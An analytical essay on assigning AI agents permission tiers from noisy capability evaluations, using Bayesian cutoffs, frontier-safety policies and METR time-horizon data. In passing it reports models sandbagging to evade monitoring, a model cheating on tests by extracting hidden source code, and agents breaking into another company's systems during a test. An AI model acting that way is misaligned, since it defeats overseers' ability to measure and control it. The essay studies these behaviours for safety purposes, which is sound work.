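# Sorting AI agents into permission tiers when their capabilities are hidden and evaluations are noisy

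## The decision: how much to allow an agent on the strength of a test

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf. It may write and run code, answer email, place orders or operate other programs. Someone has to decide how much each agent may do. A developer decides whether to release a new model and with which safeguards. A company decides whether an agent may repair a database or only suggest repairs, and a user decides whether to click "allow". Economists call the party that sets the terms the *principal* and the party that works under those terms the *agent*, so an AI agent is also an agent in the economic sense.

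The principal would like to base the decision on the agent's *capability*, meaning what it can do, but nobody can observe that directly. A large model's abilities emerge from training, and its makers learn about them afterwards by testing. A test gives a *score*, which contains error because the tasks are a small sample of the work that matters, the same model does better on some runs than on others, and the testers may miss the prompt or tool that would have brought out its best performance. The principal uses the score to put the agent into a *tier*, one of a few levels of permission or reward, and treats every agent in a tier the same. A *cutoff* is a score at which the tier changes, and a *schedule* is the announced rule that assigns a tier to each score.

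A tier that is too generous lets a clumsy agent corrupt the database or gives a dangerous one unrestricted internet access, while one that is too strict prevents useful work. Choosing a tier gets harder when the agent or its maker stands to gain from a particular score, because the score then depends on what the agent chose to show.

### Capability and authorization

In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) treats an agent's capability (what it can do) and its *authorization* (what it may do) as distinct economic objects. The principal controls authorization and can withhold tools, accounts, computing power or network access however well the agent could use them. Human organisations make the same distinction when they require an able employee to get a signature before acting. With software, the principal can often go further and make the forbidden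 act impossible, at least while the controls hold.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a workplace scheme of this kind at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate a system's capability from C1 to C5 by what it observably does. That rating caps the autonomy the system can be allowed, on a scale from A1 to A5. A risk review then sets the actual autonomy level at or below the cap.

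| Level | Capability (C): the system can | Allowed autonomy (A): the system may | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | return a result when called | do single, bounded tasks on request | does the work, using the agent as a tool |
| 2 | reason well enough to help with decisions | advise, without acting | instructs and decides |
| 3 | plan and use tools to finish a set task | carry out workflows, with approval, reversibility or other mitigation | supervises |
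| 4 | plan from a goal and run open-ended workflows | pursue a goal within fixed limits, without step-by-step approval | sets goals and constraints |
| 5 | run whole operations, monitor and adapt | act on delegated authority | sets policies |

Zheng and colleagues report two deployed systems, each run one level below the highest level its capability rating allows. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It rates C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data systems downstream. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It rates C3 but runs at A2, as an adviser only, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is at the bottom of a well. Because capability is rated separately from permission, the company can move the data-repair system between A2 and A3 as its safeguards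 improve, without assessing its capability again. The two cases can't show how reliably reviewers assign the levels, and Zheng and colleagues leave calibration and consistency across teams to future work.

A tier can also consist of rewards. Permissions determine which actions an agent can take, while rewards change how much each available action is worth to it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) represents both as a list of payoffs for actions. Moderate payoffs correspond to training, in which developers reinforce the behaviour they want. Extreme payoffs correspond to permissions, with a forbidden action given a payoff of minus infinity. In practice, blocking an action works even on an agent whose aims nobody understands, whereas a reward works only if the agent responds to it.

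### Rising and falling schedules

ExxonMobil's ceilings rise with capability. Such a *rising schedule*, which lets an agent do more the better it performs, is the natural form for tests of competence. Tests of dangerous capability need a *falling schedule*, under which a higher score brings less access or more safeguards. OpenAI's rules on hacking ability are a current example.

Suppose the agent, or whoever profits from it, wants more access. Under a rising schedule, it gains by looking stronger than it is. This is hard because an agent can't solve a problem that is beyond it, though it can get lucky, and training aimed at the particular test can raise its score without raising its ability. Under a falling schedule, it gains by looking weaker, and it can do that just by getting things wrong on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on the premise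 that an agent can hide capability but can't fake it. There is some evidence for the worry in current systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

One agent may face both kinds of schedule at once, for closely related skills. When a coding agent is good at finding bugs, an employer gives it more autonomy, while its developer puts it under tighter safeguards.

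### Frontier-safety policies as schedules

The companies that build the most capable models publish policies that tie safeguards to test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical, which create three tiers. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from an earlier version because they played no part in its operations. The two remaining levels map to specific commitments, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

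In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs the safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

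OpenAI does not use a formula to turn a test score into a tier. It sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can order deeper investigation, and makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, and the company's leadership then decides. OpenAI allows for the possibility that a model may be more capable than its tests show. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it tests versions that rarely refuse a request. Under its framework, if a model sandbags, testers should use methods that overcome the sandbagging or, failing that, set a conservative upper bound on the model's true results. This caution makes sense if a missed danger does much more harm than a false alarm.

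GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the top tier, Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it began to act on that possibility before it had firmer evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes what came next. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have met the material in training, so it built a fresh set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. On that set, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also saw it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI then placed it at Critical.

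The company released Astra two days later. Under this policy, *unguarded* access falls as capability rises. Ordinary users get Astra with trained refusals and automatic monitoring. Advanced cybersecurity work is open at first to a small group of testers, and later through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive uses. OpenAI gives accounts it considers risky a stricter model. So the decision also depends on a measurement of the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% is a noisy score too, and attackers will look for prompts the testers didn't think of.

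Other developers work similarly. Bergemann and colleagues cite Anthropic and Google DeepMind as developers that let evaluations determine how far to deploy a model. OpenAI notes that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Type, commitment and incentive compatibility

In game theory, an agent's *type* is its private characteristics: what it can do, what it knows and what it prefers. Two agents with equal ability but different aims are different types, and a test of ability alone won't distinguish them.

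*Commitment* is the principal's ability to fix the schedule in advance and keep to it after seeing the score. An agent has little reason to score high if it expects the principal to abandon the schedule after seeing a high score, or to drop restrictions once they become burdensome.

OpenAI's framework shows how hard this is. The 2025 version left the top tier, Critical, largely unspecified. If a model reached it, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the document before any model got that far. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, pointed out that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities. Its separate objection, that the policy wasn't much of a commitment, concerned the level of assurance. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a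 comparable system without them, provided OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

Then a model got that far. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra. In the breach, which happened in July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI says the changes tighten its standards, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and that may well be true. The framework is still a weak form of commitment, because nobody could have known beforehand what the top tier would entail.

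Competition makes it harder to keep to a schedule. Later that autumn, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide thresholds, with proof of adequate safeguards required to pass each one. The thresholds would be measured using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. One reason OpenAI gave was that it had made a real sacrifice by pausing work on its strongest models in September, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment on release.

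A schedule is *incentive compatible* if no agent gains by misrepresenting its type. Treating every agent the same meets this condition but ignores the test. A schedule that simply reduces access as scores rise doesn't meet it when agents want access and can fail on purpose. Those agents need another reason to perform honestly, such as a reward for high scores or a good chance of being caught if they hold back.

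### Who is the strategic party?

All this vocabulary describes an agent that wants something, which is easy to accept when the agent is the developer. A company earns money from access to its models, and restrictions add to its costs. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. The developer is the principal in relation to its model and an agent in relation to a regulator or the public. It also runs most of the tests, so it can lower a dangerous-capability score by testing less thoroughly, even if the model hides nothing. OpenAI acted against this incentive when it placed Astra in its own most restrictive tier, but one case doesn't remove the incentive.

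Outside testers are the obvious remedy, but their contracts can leave the company being tested with some control over the evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that one of them, Apollo Research, announced. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

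Bergemann and colleagues offer two ways to understand the claim that a model has preferences. The literal one is that its preferences are the rewards from its training. They concede that this is murky, because developers first reward a model for predicting text and then modify those rewards in complicated ways, and the result is opaque. The other comes from the economics of revealed preference. If a system's choices are coherent enough, one can describe them *as if* the system were maximising something, and "preference" is shorthand for that pattern. They point out that an auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how the brain produces a bid.

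The UK AI Security Institute gives a practical argument for talking this way in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. It hopes that methods designed for strategic agents will keep working as models improve, and says that current models' deception and flattery are arguably already evidence of strategy. Tian likewise considers the experimental evidence of strategic underperformance and related behaviour reason enough to stop assuming that a model's abilities and aims are transparent.

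The as-if reading, however, holds only so far as the model's choices are coherent. A model that fails under one wording of a task and succeeds under another may have no stable aim for a schedule to work on, and Bergemann and colleagues note that in most settings a model's preferences depend on the instructions it has received. AISI lists a further departure from the textbook case, which is that a developer can respond to what an agent did by retraining it, and so change what it wants. A low score may also come from a bad prompt, a missing tool or a trained refusal, and a principal who mistakes it for strategy will redesign incentives when a better test would have been enough. OpenAI's definition of sandbagging avoids the issue by leaving out desires and referring only to a model's ability and propensity to respond to evaluations in a way that diverges significantly from its performance under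 real conditions.

Describing a model as if it were strategic seems justified when its behaviour shifts with the stakes. If its score drops when its instructions tie a low score to wider access, and recovers when they don't, we can predict that pattern by assuming the model is strategic, but not by assuming it is merely unreliable. Where no such pattern appears, noise and poor testing are the better first guess.

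### A small model

A simple example puts numbers on these ideas. Let capability *c* follow a standard normal distribution across agents, so that the average agent has *c* = 0, about 16% of agents lie above 1 and about 2% above 2. An agent that does its best gets the score

*s* = *c* + *ε*,

where the error *ε* is normal with mean zero and standard deviation *τ*, independent of *c*. An agent that holds back shows a performance below *c*, and the error comes on top of that. When all agents do their best, scores have variance 1 + *τ*², of which capability contributes 1. The share that reflects capability is the *reliability* of the test:

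*ρ* = 1/(1 + *τ*²).

The reliability is 0.8 when *τ* = 0.5 and falls to 0.5 when *τ* = 1, which means half the variation in scores is due to luck. The letter *k* stands for a cutoff.

Suppose *τ* = 0.5 and a falling schedule restricts every agent with a score above *k* = 1. An agent with *c* = 1.5 that does its best is restricted with probability Φ((1.5 − 1)/0.5) = Φ(1), about 84%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If it performs like an agent with *c* = 0.5, the probability drops to Φ(−1), about 16%. If a score above 1 instead brings more access, an agent with *c* = 0.5 gains that access about 16% of the time, by luck, but it cannot perform like an agent with *c* = 1.5, honestly or dishonestly.

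The model is crude. Real capability has many dimensions, and nobody knows how it is distributed across agents. A perfect score like Astra's on ExploitBench also doesn't fit the model, because the test can't measure capability beyond what earns full marks.

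## From a noisy score to a single cutoff

Suppose for now that every agent does its best on the test. The principal has to estimate each agent's capability from its score. In the running example, the best estimate for an agent that scores 2 is a capability below 2.

### Estimating capability from a score

An agent can score 2 with a capability of 2 and no error, a capability of 1 and an error of +1, or a capability of 3 and an error of −1. The two errors are equally likely, but agents at 1 are about 55 times as common as agents at 3 because capability follows a standard normal distribution. A high score is therefore more likely to overstate an agent's capability than to understate it, so the principal should adjust its estimate towards the average.

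Bayes' rule gives the size of the pull. It combines the *prior*, which is the distribution of capability before the test, with the likelihood of the observed score at each level of capability. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution of capability given the score. Here the posterior density of *c* is proportional to

exp(−*c*²/2) × exp(−(*s* − *c*)²/(2*τ*²)).

The first factor is the prior and the second is the likelihood of an error of size *s* − *c*. Collecting the terms in *c* gives another normal distribution, whose variance is 1/(1 + 1/*τ*²). Since *ρ* = 1/(1 + *τ*²), this simplifies to

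posterior mean = *ρs*, posterior variance = 1 − *ρ*.

With a reliability of 0.8, a score of 2 gives an estimate of 1.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. With a reliability of 0.5, the same score gives an estimate of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Low scores move up by the same rule, so a score of −2 gives an estimate of −1 at a reliability of 0.5.

The correction matters most for values that were selected for being extreme. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, applies this reasoning to its records of how long people need for each of its test tasks, and expects most of the longest recorded times to be overestimates.

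### When a single cutoff is enough

A single cutoff makes sense only if a higher score always makes adequate capability more probable. A sufficient condition is that higher scores are *relatively* likelier from more capable agents. Write *f*(*s* | *c*) for the likelihood of score *s* at capability *c*. For any two levels *c*′ > *c*, the ratio *f*(*s* | *c*′)/*f*(*s* | *c*) must rise with *s*. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. In the running example the ratio is

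exp[(*c*′ − *c*)(*s* − (*c* + *c*′)/2)/*τ*²],

which does rise with *s*. Let *a* be the lowest capability that is adequate for the permission. Under this condition the probability that *c* ≥ *a* rises with the score whatever the prior. However sure the principal wants to be, there is one score above which she is sure enough.

Leaked answers can break the condition. Suppose *τ* = 0.5 and an agent is adequate if its capability is at least 0. Suppose also that 5% of agents met the test questions in training and score around 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, regardless of their capability. An agent that scores 2 is almost certainly adequate. An agent that scores 4 has probably seen the answers, because agents that haven't seen them very rarely score that high. Its score is therefore almost no evidence of its capability, and its chance of being adequate is about 51%. A principal who wants to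 be 90% sure that an agent is adequate should accept scores from about 0.72 to 2.87 and refuse those just above. OpenAI's fresh set of hacking tasks for GPT-6 Astra was a sensible response to this problem.

Errors that are occasionally enormous cause a milder problem. Suppose agents have a capability of either 1 or −1, and the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, of scale 1. A score of 1.4 then favours the stronger kind by nearly 6 to 1, but a score of 10 favours it by only 1.5 to 1, because a score that far out is most likely the result of an enormous error, which either kind of agent could get.

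The value of granting the permission must also go from negative to positive only once as capability rises. That isn't guaranteed when the agent's aims differ from the principal's. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat delegation to an AI as a decision made under uncertainty about the accuracy of its beliefs, the closeness of its values to the principal's, and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. An agent with more reach faces different problems, some of them worse, so a principal may be right not to delegate even to an agent whose choices she would trust on any given problem. They prove that delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment of values. But delegating one kind of decision can be worthwhile despite significant misalignment, if the agent is accurate enough or has enough reach. This is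 a good reason to set the cutoff separately for each permission, where the stakes are at least roughly known.

### Setting the cutoff from the costs of error

Let *B* be the benefit of granting the permission to an adequate agent and *H* the harm of granting it to an inadequate one. Refusing yields zero. If the agent is adequate with probability *p*, granting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. This is at least zero when

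*p* ≥ *H*/(*B* + *H*).

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters. If the two are equal, the principal needs to be 50% sure, and if the harm is nine times the benefit, she needs to be 90% sure.

In the running example, the posterior probability of adequacy is Φ((*ρs* − *a*)/√(1 − *ρ*)). Setting it equal to the required probability and solving for the score gives the cutoff

*k* = [*a* + √(1 − *ρ*) × Φ⁻¹(*H*/(*B* + *H*))]/*ρ*,

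where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations; Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Take *B* = 1, *H* = 9 and *a* = 0, so that half of all agents are adequate. At *ρ* = 0.6 the cutoff is 0.632 × 1.28/0.6, or about 1.35. At *ρ* = 0.9 it is 0.316 × 1.28/0.9, or about 0.45.

| | *ρ* = 0.6 | *ρ* = 0.9 | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Agents admitted | 15% | 33% | 50% |
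| Adequate agents refused | 72% | 34% | 0% |
| Inadequate agents among those admitted | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Average net benefit per agent tested | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Most of the loss from a poor test comes from capable agents that the principal has to turn away. Raising the test's reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 is worth about 0.2*B* per agent tested (last row).

A principal who admits every agent whose *estimated* capability is adequate does much worse. Her cutoff here is 0, and an agent at that cutoff is as likely to be inadequate as adequate. With *ρ* = 0.6, she loses about 0.59 per agent tested, which is worse than refusing everyone.

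### The same rule for dangerous capability

Under a falling schedule the wrong grant is open access for an agent with a dangerous ability. Let *d* be the level at which the ability becomes dangerous, *B* the benefit of leaving a harmless agent unrestricted, and *H* the harm of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. The principal should restrict the agent once the probability that *c* ≥ *d* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*), which is 10% with the same stakes as before. The cutoff is now

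*k* = [*d* − √(1 − *ρ*) × Φ⁻¹(*H*/(*B* + *H*))]/*ρ*,

and the restrictions apply above it. If *d* = 1, about 16% of agents are dangerous. The cutoff is 0.66 at *ρ* = 0.9, which restricts 27% of agents, and 0.32 at *ρ* = 0.6, which restricts 40%. The worse test leads to more restriction, as most people would expect.

When the dangerous ability is rare, a worse test can lead to a higher cutoff. If *d* = 2, only about 2% of agents are dangerous, and the cutoff is 1.98 at *ρ* = 0.6 but 1.77 at *ρ* = 0.9. A poor test raises many false alarms about a rare ability, so the rule discounts a high score heavily. A principal who finds the higher cutoff reckless probably thinks that *H* is more than nine times *B*. With *H* = 99, she restricts an agent at a 1% probability of danger, and the cutoffs fall to 0.88 and 1.40. OpenAI acted like a principal with a large *H* when it tightened controls on Astra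 because it could not rule out Critical capability.

### Different thresholds for different permissions

Since the required probability depends on the stakes, a permission that can do more damage should need stronger evidence. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this idea on tool permissions such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The uncertainty there is about whether a task needs a permission, rather than how capable the agent is. A classifier reads the task description and gives each permission a confidence score. The agent gets only the permissions whose scores reach a threshold, which can be higher for riskier permissions.

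The data are 600 synthetic office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the permissions it needs, from a set of 15 at three levels of risk. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks, then tested both it and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 100. Haiku, a general-purpose model, had seen only six examples. "Excess risk" in the table below adds up the unneeded permissions granted per task, counting each as 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk.

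| Threshold for high / middle / low risk | RoBERTa: excess risk | RoBERTa: tasks fully served | Haiku: excess risk | Haiku: tasks fully served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.65 | 78% | 1.12 | 89% |
| 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.42 | 73% | 0.67 | 78% |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 84% | 2.88 | 90% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 82% | 1.26 | 89% |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 79% | 1.12 | 89% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 79% | 0.91 | 86% |

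Noyan recommends RoBERTa with the last setting. It has less excess risk than a flat 0.5 and serves about as many tasks. A flat 0.8 is safer still, but it leaves six more tasks in every hundred without something they need. With 100 test tasks, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 4 points, so the ranking of neighbouring settings is uncertain.

Noyan had decided beforehand that fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission and that precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the permissions) should be at least 0.90. No setting met both requirements. With the recommended setting, 21% of tasks lacked a needed permission. Much of the remaining excess risk came from permissions that were too broad. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of it, because the same permission covers harmless and sensitive data. When Noyan simulated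 a fixed list of approved cases for external email, the share of tasks lacking a permission fell from 21% to 18% and precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier would perform on a task description written to deceive it.

If the confidences were true probabilities, the cost formula would make thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 right for permissions whose harm is 4, 1.5 and 0.67 times their benefit. Noyan compared preset thresholds without estimating these harms or benefits. The RoBERTa classifier's training also gave extra weight to examples where a task needed a permission, which tends to inflate the confidences. Applying the formula would first require checking that about 80% of the cases with a confidence of 0.8 really need the permission.

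### Where the noise comes from

So far *τ* has been a single number. In practice it has parts that respond differently to more testing. Suppose a test has *n* items. Each brings its own independent error with variance *σ*², and all the items share a further error with variance *ω*². Then

*τ*² = *σ*²/*n* + *ω*².

If all the error is independent, using six times as many items raises the reliability from 0.6 to 0.9. If half the error variance is shared, the same increase in items raises it only to 0.72, and adding more items can't raise it above 0.75.

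*Sampling error*, which arises because a test contains only some of the tasks it might have contained, belongs to the part that shrinks. METR's measurements show how large it can be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives an agent tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and establishes how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve,

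probability of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* the steepness of the decline. METR calls *h* the agent's 50% *time horizon*. It measures the difficulty of tasks, so an agent may finish a ten-hour task in much less than ten hours. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its own tasks and attempts and fits the curve again each time.

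METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the best models' horizon doubled about every four months on METR's original trend. At that rate, the interval spans about eleven months of progress. A cutoff at 12 or 30 hours would fall inside the interval.

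The interval is so wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. Tasks that an agent always passes or always fails do little to locate its limit, so a suite needs many tasks near the cutoff. Adding long tasks helped in January, when METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

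But METR had timed humans on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In the March analysis of its methods, METR found that about 80% of such estimates come within a factor of four of the true length. One rough correction for errors in task length lowered the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Adding more tasks averages out the random part of this error but doesn't remove a general tendency to overestimate the longest tasks.

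*Grader error* also has a part that shrinks as items are added and a part that doesn't. Occasional slips average out over many items, but a consistent preference for a certain style of answer biases every item in the same way. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, cites evidence that changing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers stay the same, and that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Mahran argues that a grader can't reward a distinction it can't perceive. If a sound proof and a subtly flawed one look the same to the grader, they get the same mark, however many proofs it grades. Adding another grader helps only if it can tell apart some answers that the first confuses.

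This problem is likely to grow as tests move towards work that no program can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks, which should reduce sampling error at the top of the range, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. Scores on tasks like these depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

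*Weak elicitation* means that the testers fail to bring out the agent's best performance, even though the agent isn't holding back. They may have set too small a budget or used the wrong *harness*, the software that connects a model to its task and manages its memory and actions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a proprietary one. Testing on more puzzles would make both scores more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them. The relevant score for a permission decision is the one from the harness the agent will actually use, while for a danger decision it is the best score anyone could plausibly get.

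Unlike sampling error, weak elicitation only lowers scores. If the principal thinks testers fall short of an agent's best by 0.5 on average, she should add 0.5 to the score *before* shrinking it towards the average. She usually doesn't know the shortfall, which is a good reason to treat a dangerous-capability score as a lower bound, as OpenAI does.

With *disputed scoring*, everyone can agree on what the agent did and still disagree about what it should count for. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

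| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, METR estimates that its choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. More tasks would produce more disputed attempts, so the principal has to decide how to count them based on what the score is for. An employer who wants work done as instructed should count cheating as failure. For a regulator worried about hacking, getting at hidden files may be the skill that matters, though it doesn't show that the model could have solved the original task.

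The choice of statistical method also affects the estimated horizon. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. A principal with a 10-hour cutoff would have accepted the model on its original results and rejected it on the better ones. When METR fitted about ten other reasonable curves to the same model's results, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5.

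METR did not consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Based on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. In terms of the running example, the reliability had dropped so low that METR had to rely on its prior.

### When nobody knows the prior

Sceptics may object that no such prior exists for a new model, because the standard normal distribution describes a population of agents and the next frontier model isn't a random draw from the existing ones. Forecasts for Mythos Preview show how far informed guesses can differ. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) extrapolated from other benchmark scores and predicted a horizon of about 16 hours, while the blog analysis *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours. METR's interval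 later included 16 hours but not 87.

The damage from a wrong prior is easy to calculate. If the prior mean is *m* instead of zero, the estimate of capability becomes

*ρs* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*,

so an error of *δ* in the prior mean moves the estimate by (1 − *ρ*)*δ*. The two forecasts for Mythos are 2.4 doublings apart. If horizons behaved like the running example when measured in doublings, two principals who started from those forecasts and saw the same score would end up about one doubling apart at a reliability of 0.6. At 0.9 they would be a quarter of a doubling apart, or less than 20%. A good test makes most of the disagreement disappear.

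The cutoff moves by *τ*²*δ*, which is more than the estimate moves. Suppose a new generation of agents is one unit better on average than the old, and the principal still uses the old average. At *ρ* = 0.6, her estimates are 0.4 too low and her cutoff is off by 0.67. At *ρ* = 0.9, the errors are 0.1 and 0.11. Using the old average makes her too strict under a rising schedule and too lenient under a falling one. The leniency is the greater worry because new models do tend to be better than old ones.

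She can also account for her uncertainty by widening the prior. If its standard deviation is *v*, the weight on the score becomes *v*²/(*v*² + *τ*²). Doubling *v* from 1 to 2 raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.86, so the old average has little influence.

A principal who rejects any prior can use *minimax regret*. Regret is the difference between what she gets and what she would have got had she known the agent's capability. Refusing an adequate agent causes a regret of *B* and admitting an inadequate one a regret of *H*. At a given capability, the expected regret of a cutoff *k* is

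*B* × Φ((*k* − *c*)/*τ*) if *c* ≥ *a*, and *H* × Φ((*c* − *k*)/*τ*) if *c* < *a*.

Both are largest for an agent right at the borderline, where *c* is close to *a*. A higher cutoff raises the regret from refusing adequate agents and lowers the regret from admitting inadequate ones. The worst case is smallest where the two are equal, which happens at

*k* = *a* + *τ* × Φ⁻¹(*H*/(*B* + *H*)).

With *B* = 1, *H* = 9 and *a* = 0, the minimax cutoff is 1.05 at *ρ* = 0.6 and 0.43 at *ρ* = 0.9, compared with Bayesian cutoffs of 1.35 and 0.45. It is lower because the minimax rule doesn't pull high scores towards an average. A principal who considered every capability equally likely beforehand would also choose the minimax cutoff.

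With these all-or-nothing stakes, the method's worst-case regret is *BH*/(*B* + *H*), here 0.9, however good the test is, because no test can distinguish an agent just above the borderline from one just below. A principal who ignored the scores and admitted one agent in ten at random would have the same worst-case regret.

The defect disappears if the stakes grow with distance from the borderline, so that a slightly inadequate agent does only slight harm. If the benefit is *B* × (*c* − *a*) and the harm is *H* × (*a* − *c*), with *B* and *H* still 1 and 9, the minimax-regret cutoff is about *a* + 0.81*τ*. Improving the test from *ρ* = 0.6 to *ρ* = 0.9 then lowers the cutoff from 0.66 to 0.27 and the worst-case regret from 0.35 to 0.14.

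A principal who has already tested many similar agents would discard information by using minimax regret. In the running example with all-or-nothing stakes and *ρ* = 0.6, an agent right at the minimax cutoff has an 84% chance of being adequate, below the 90% that the stakes require. Minimax regret makes more sense for the first agent of a new kind, because any average the principal could use would come from agents that may not resemble it.

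## How many tiers, and where to draw the lines

A single cutoff suits a permission that an agent either has or lacks. But many permissions come in degrees, such as a spending limit, the number of steps an agent may take before it needs approval, or the share of its work that a person checks. A principal could set a different level for every score, but most use a few tiers and must decide how many to have, how much each should allow, and where to put the cutoffs.

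In the running example, suppose an agent's ideal permission level equals its capability *c*, and giving it level *p* causes a loss of (*p* − *c*)². This treats allowing too much as just as bad as allowing too little, which is doubtful when the worry is danger. If the principal ignores the test and gives every agent the average level, 0, the average loss is 1, so all the losses below are fractions of that loss.

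### Why this is a quantization problem

The principal's best estimate of an agent's capability is still *e* = *ρs*, which leaves an error with variance 1 − *ρ* that no choice of tiers can reduce. The rest of the loss comes from giving the same permission to agents with different estimates:

average loss = (1 − *ρ*) + average of (*e* − *p*)².

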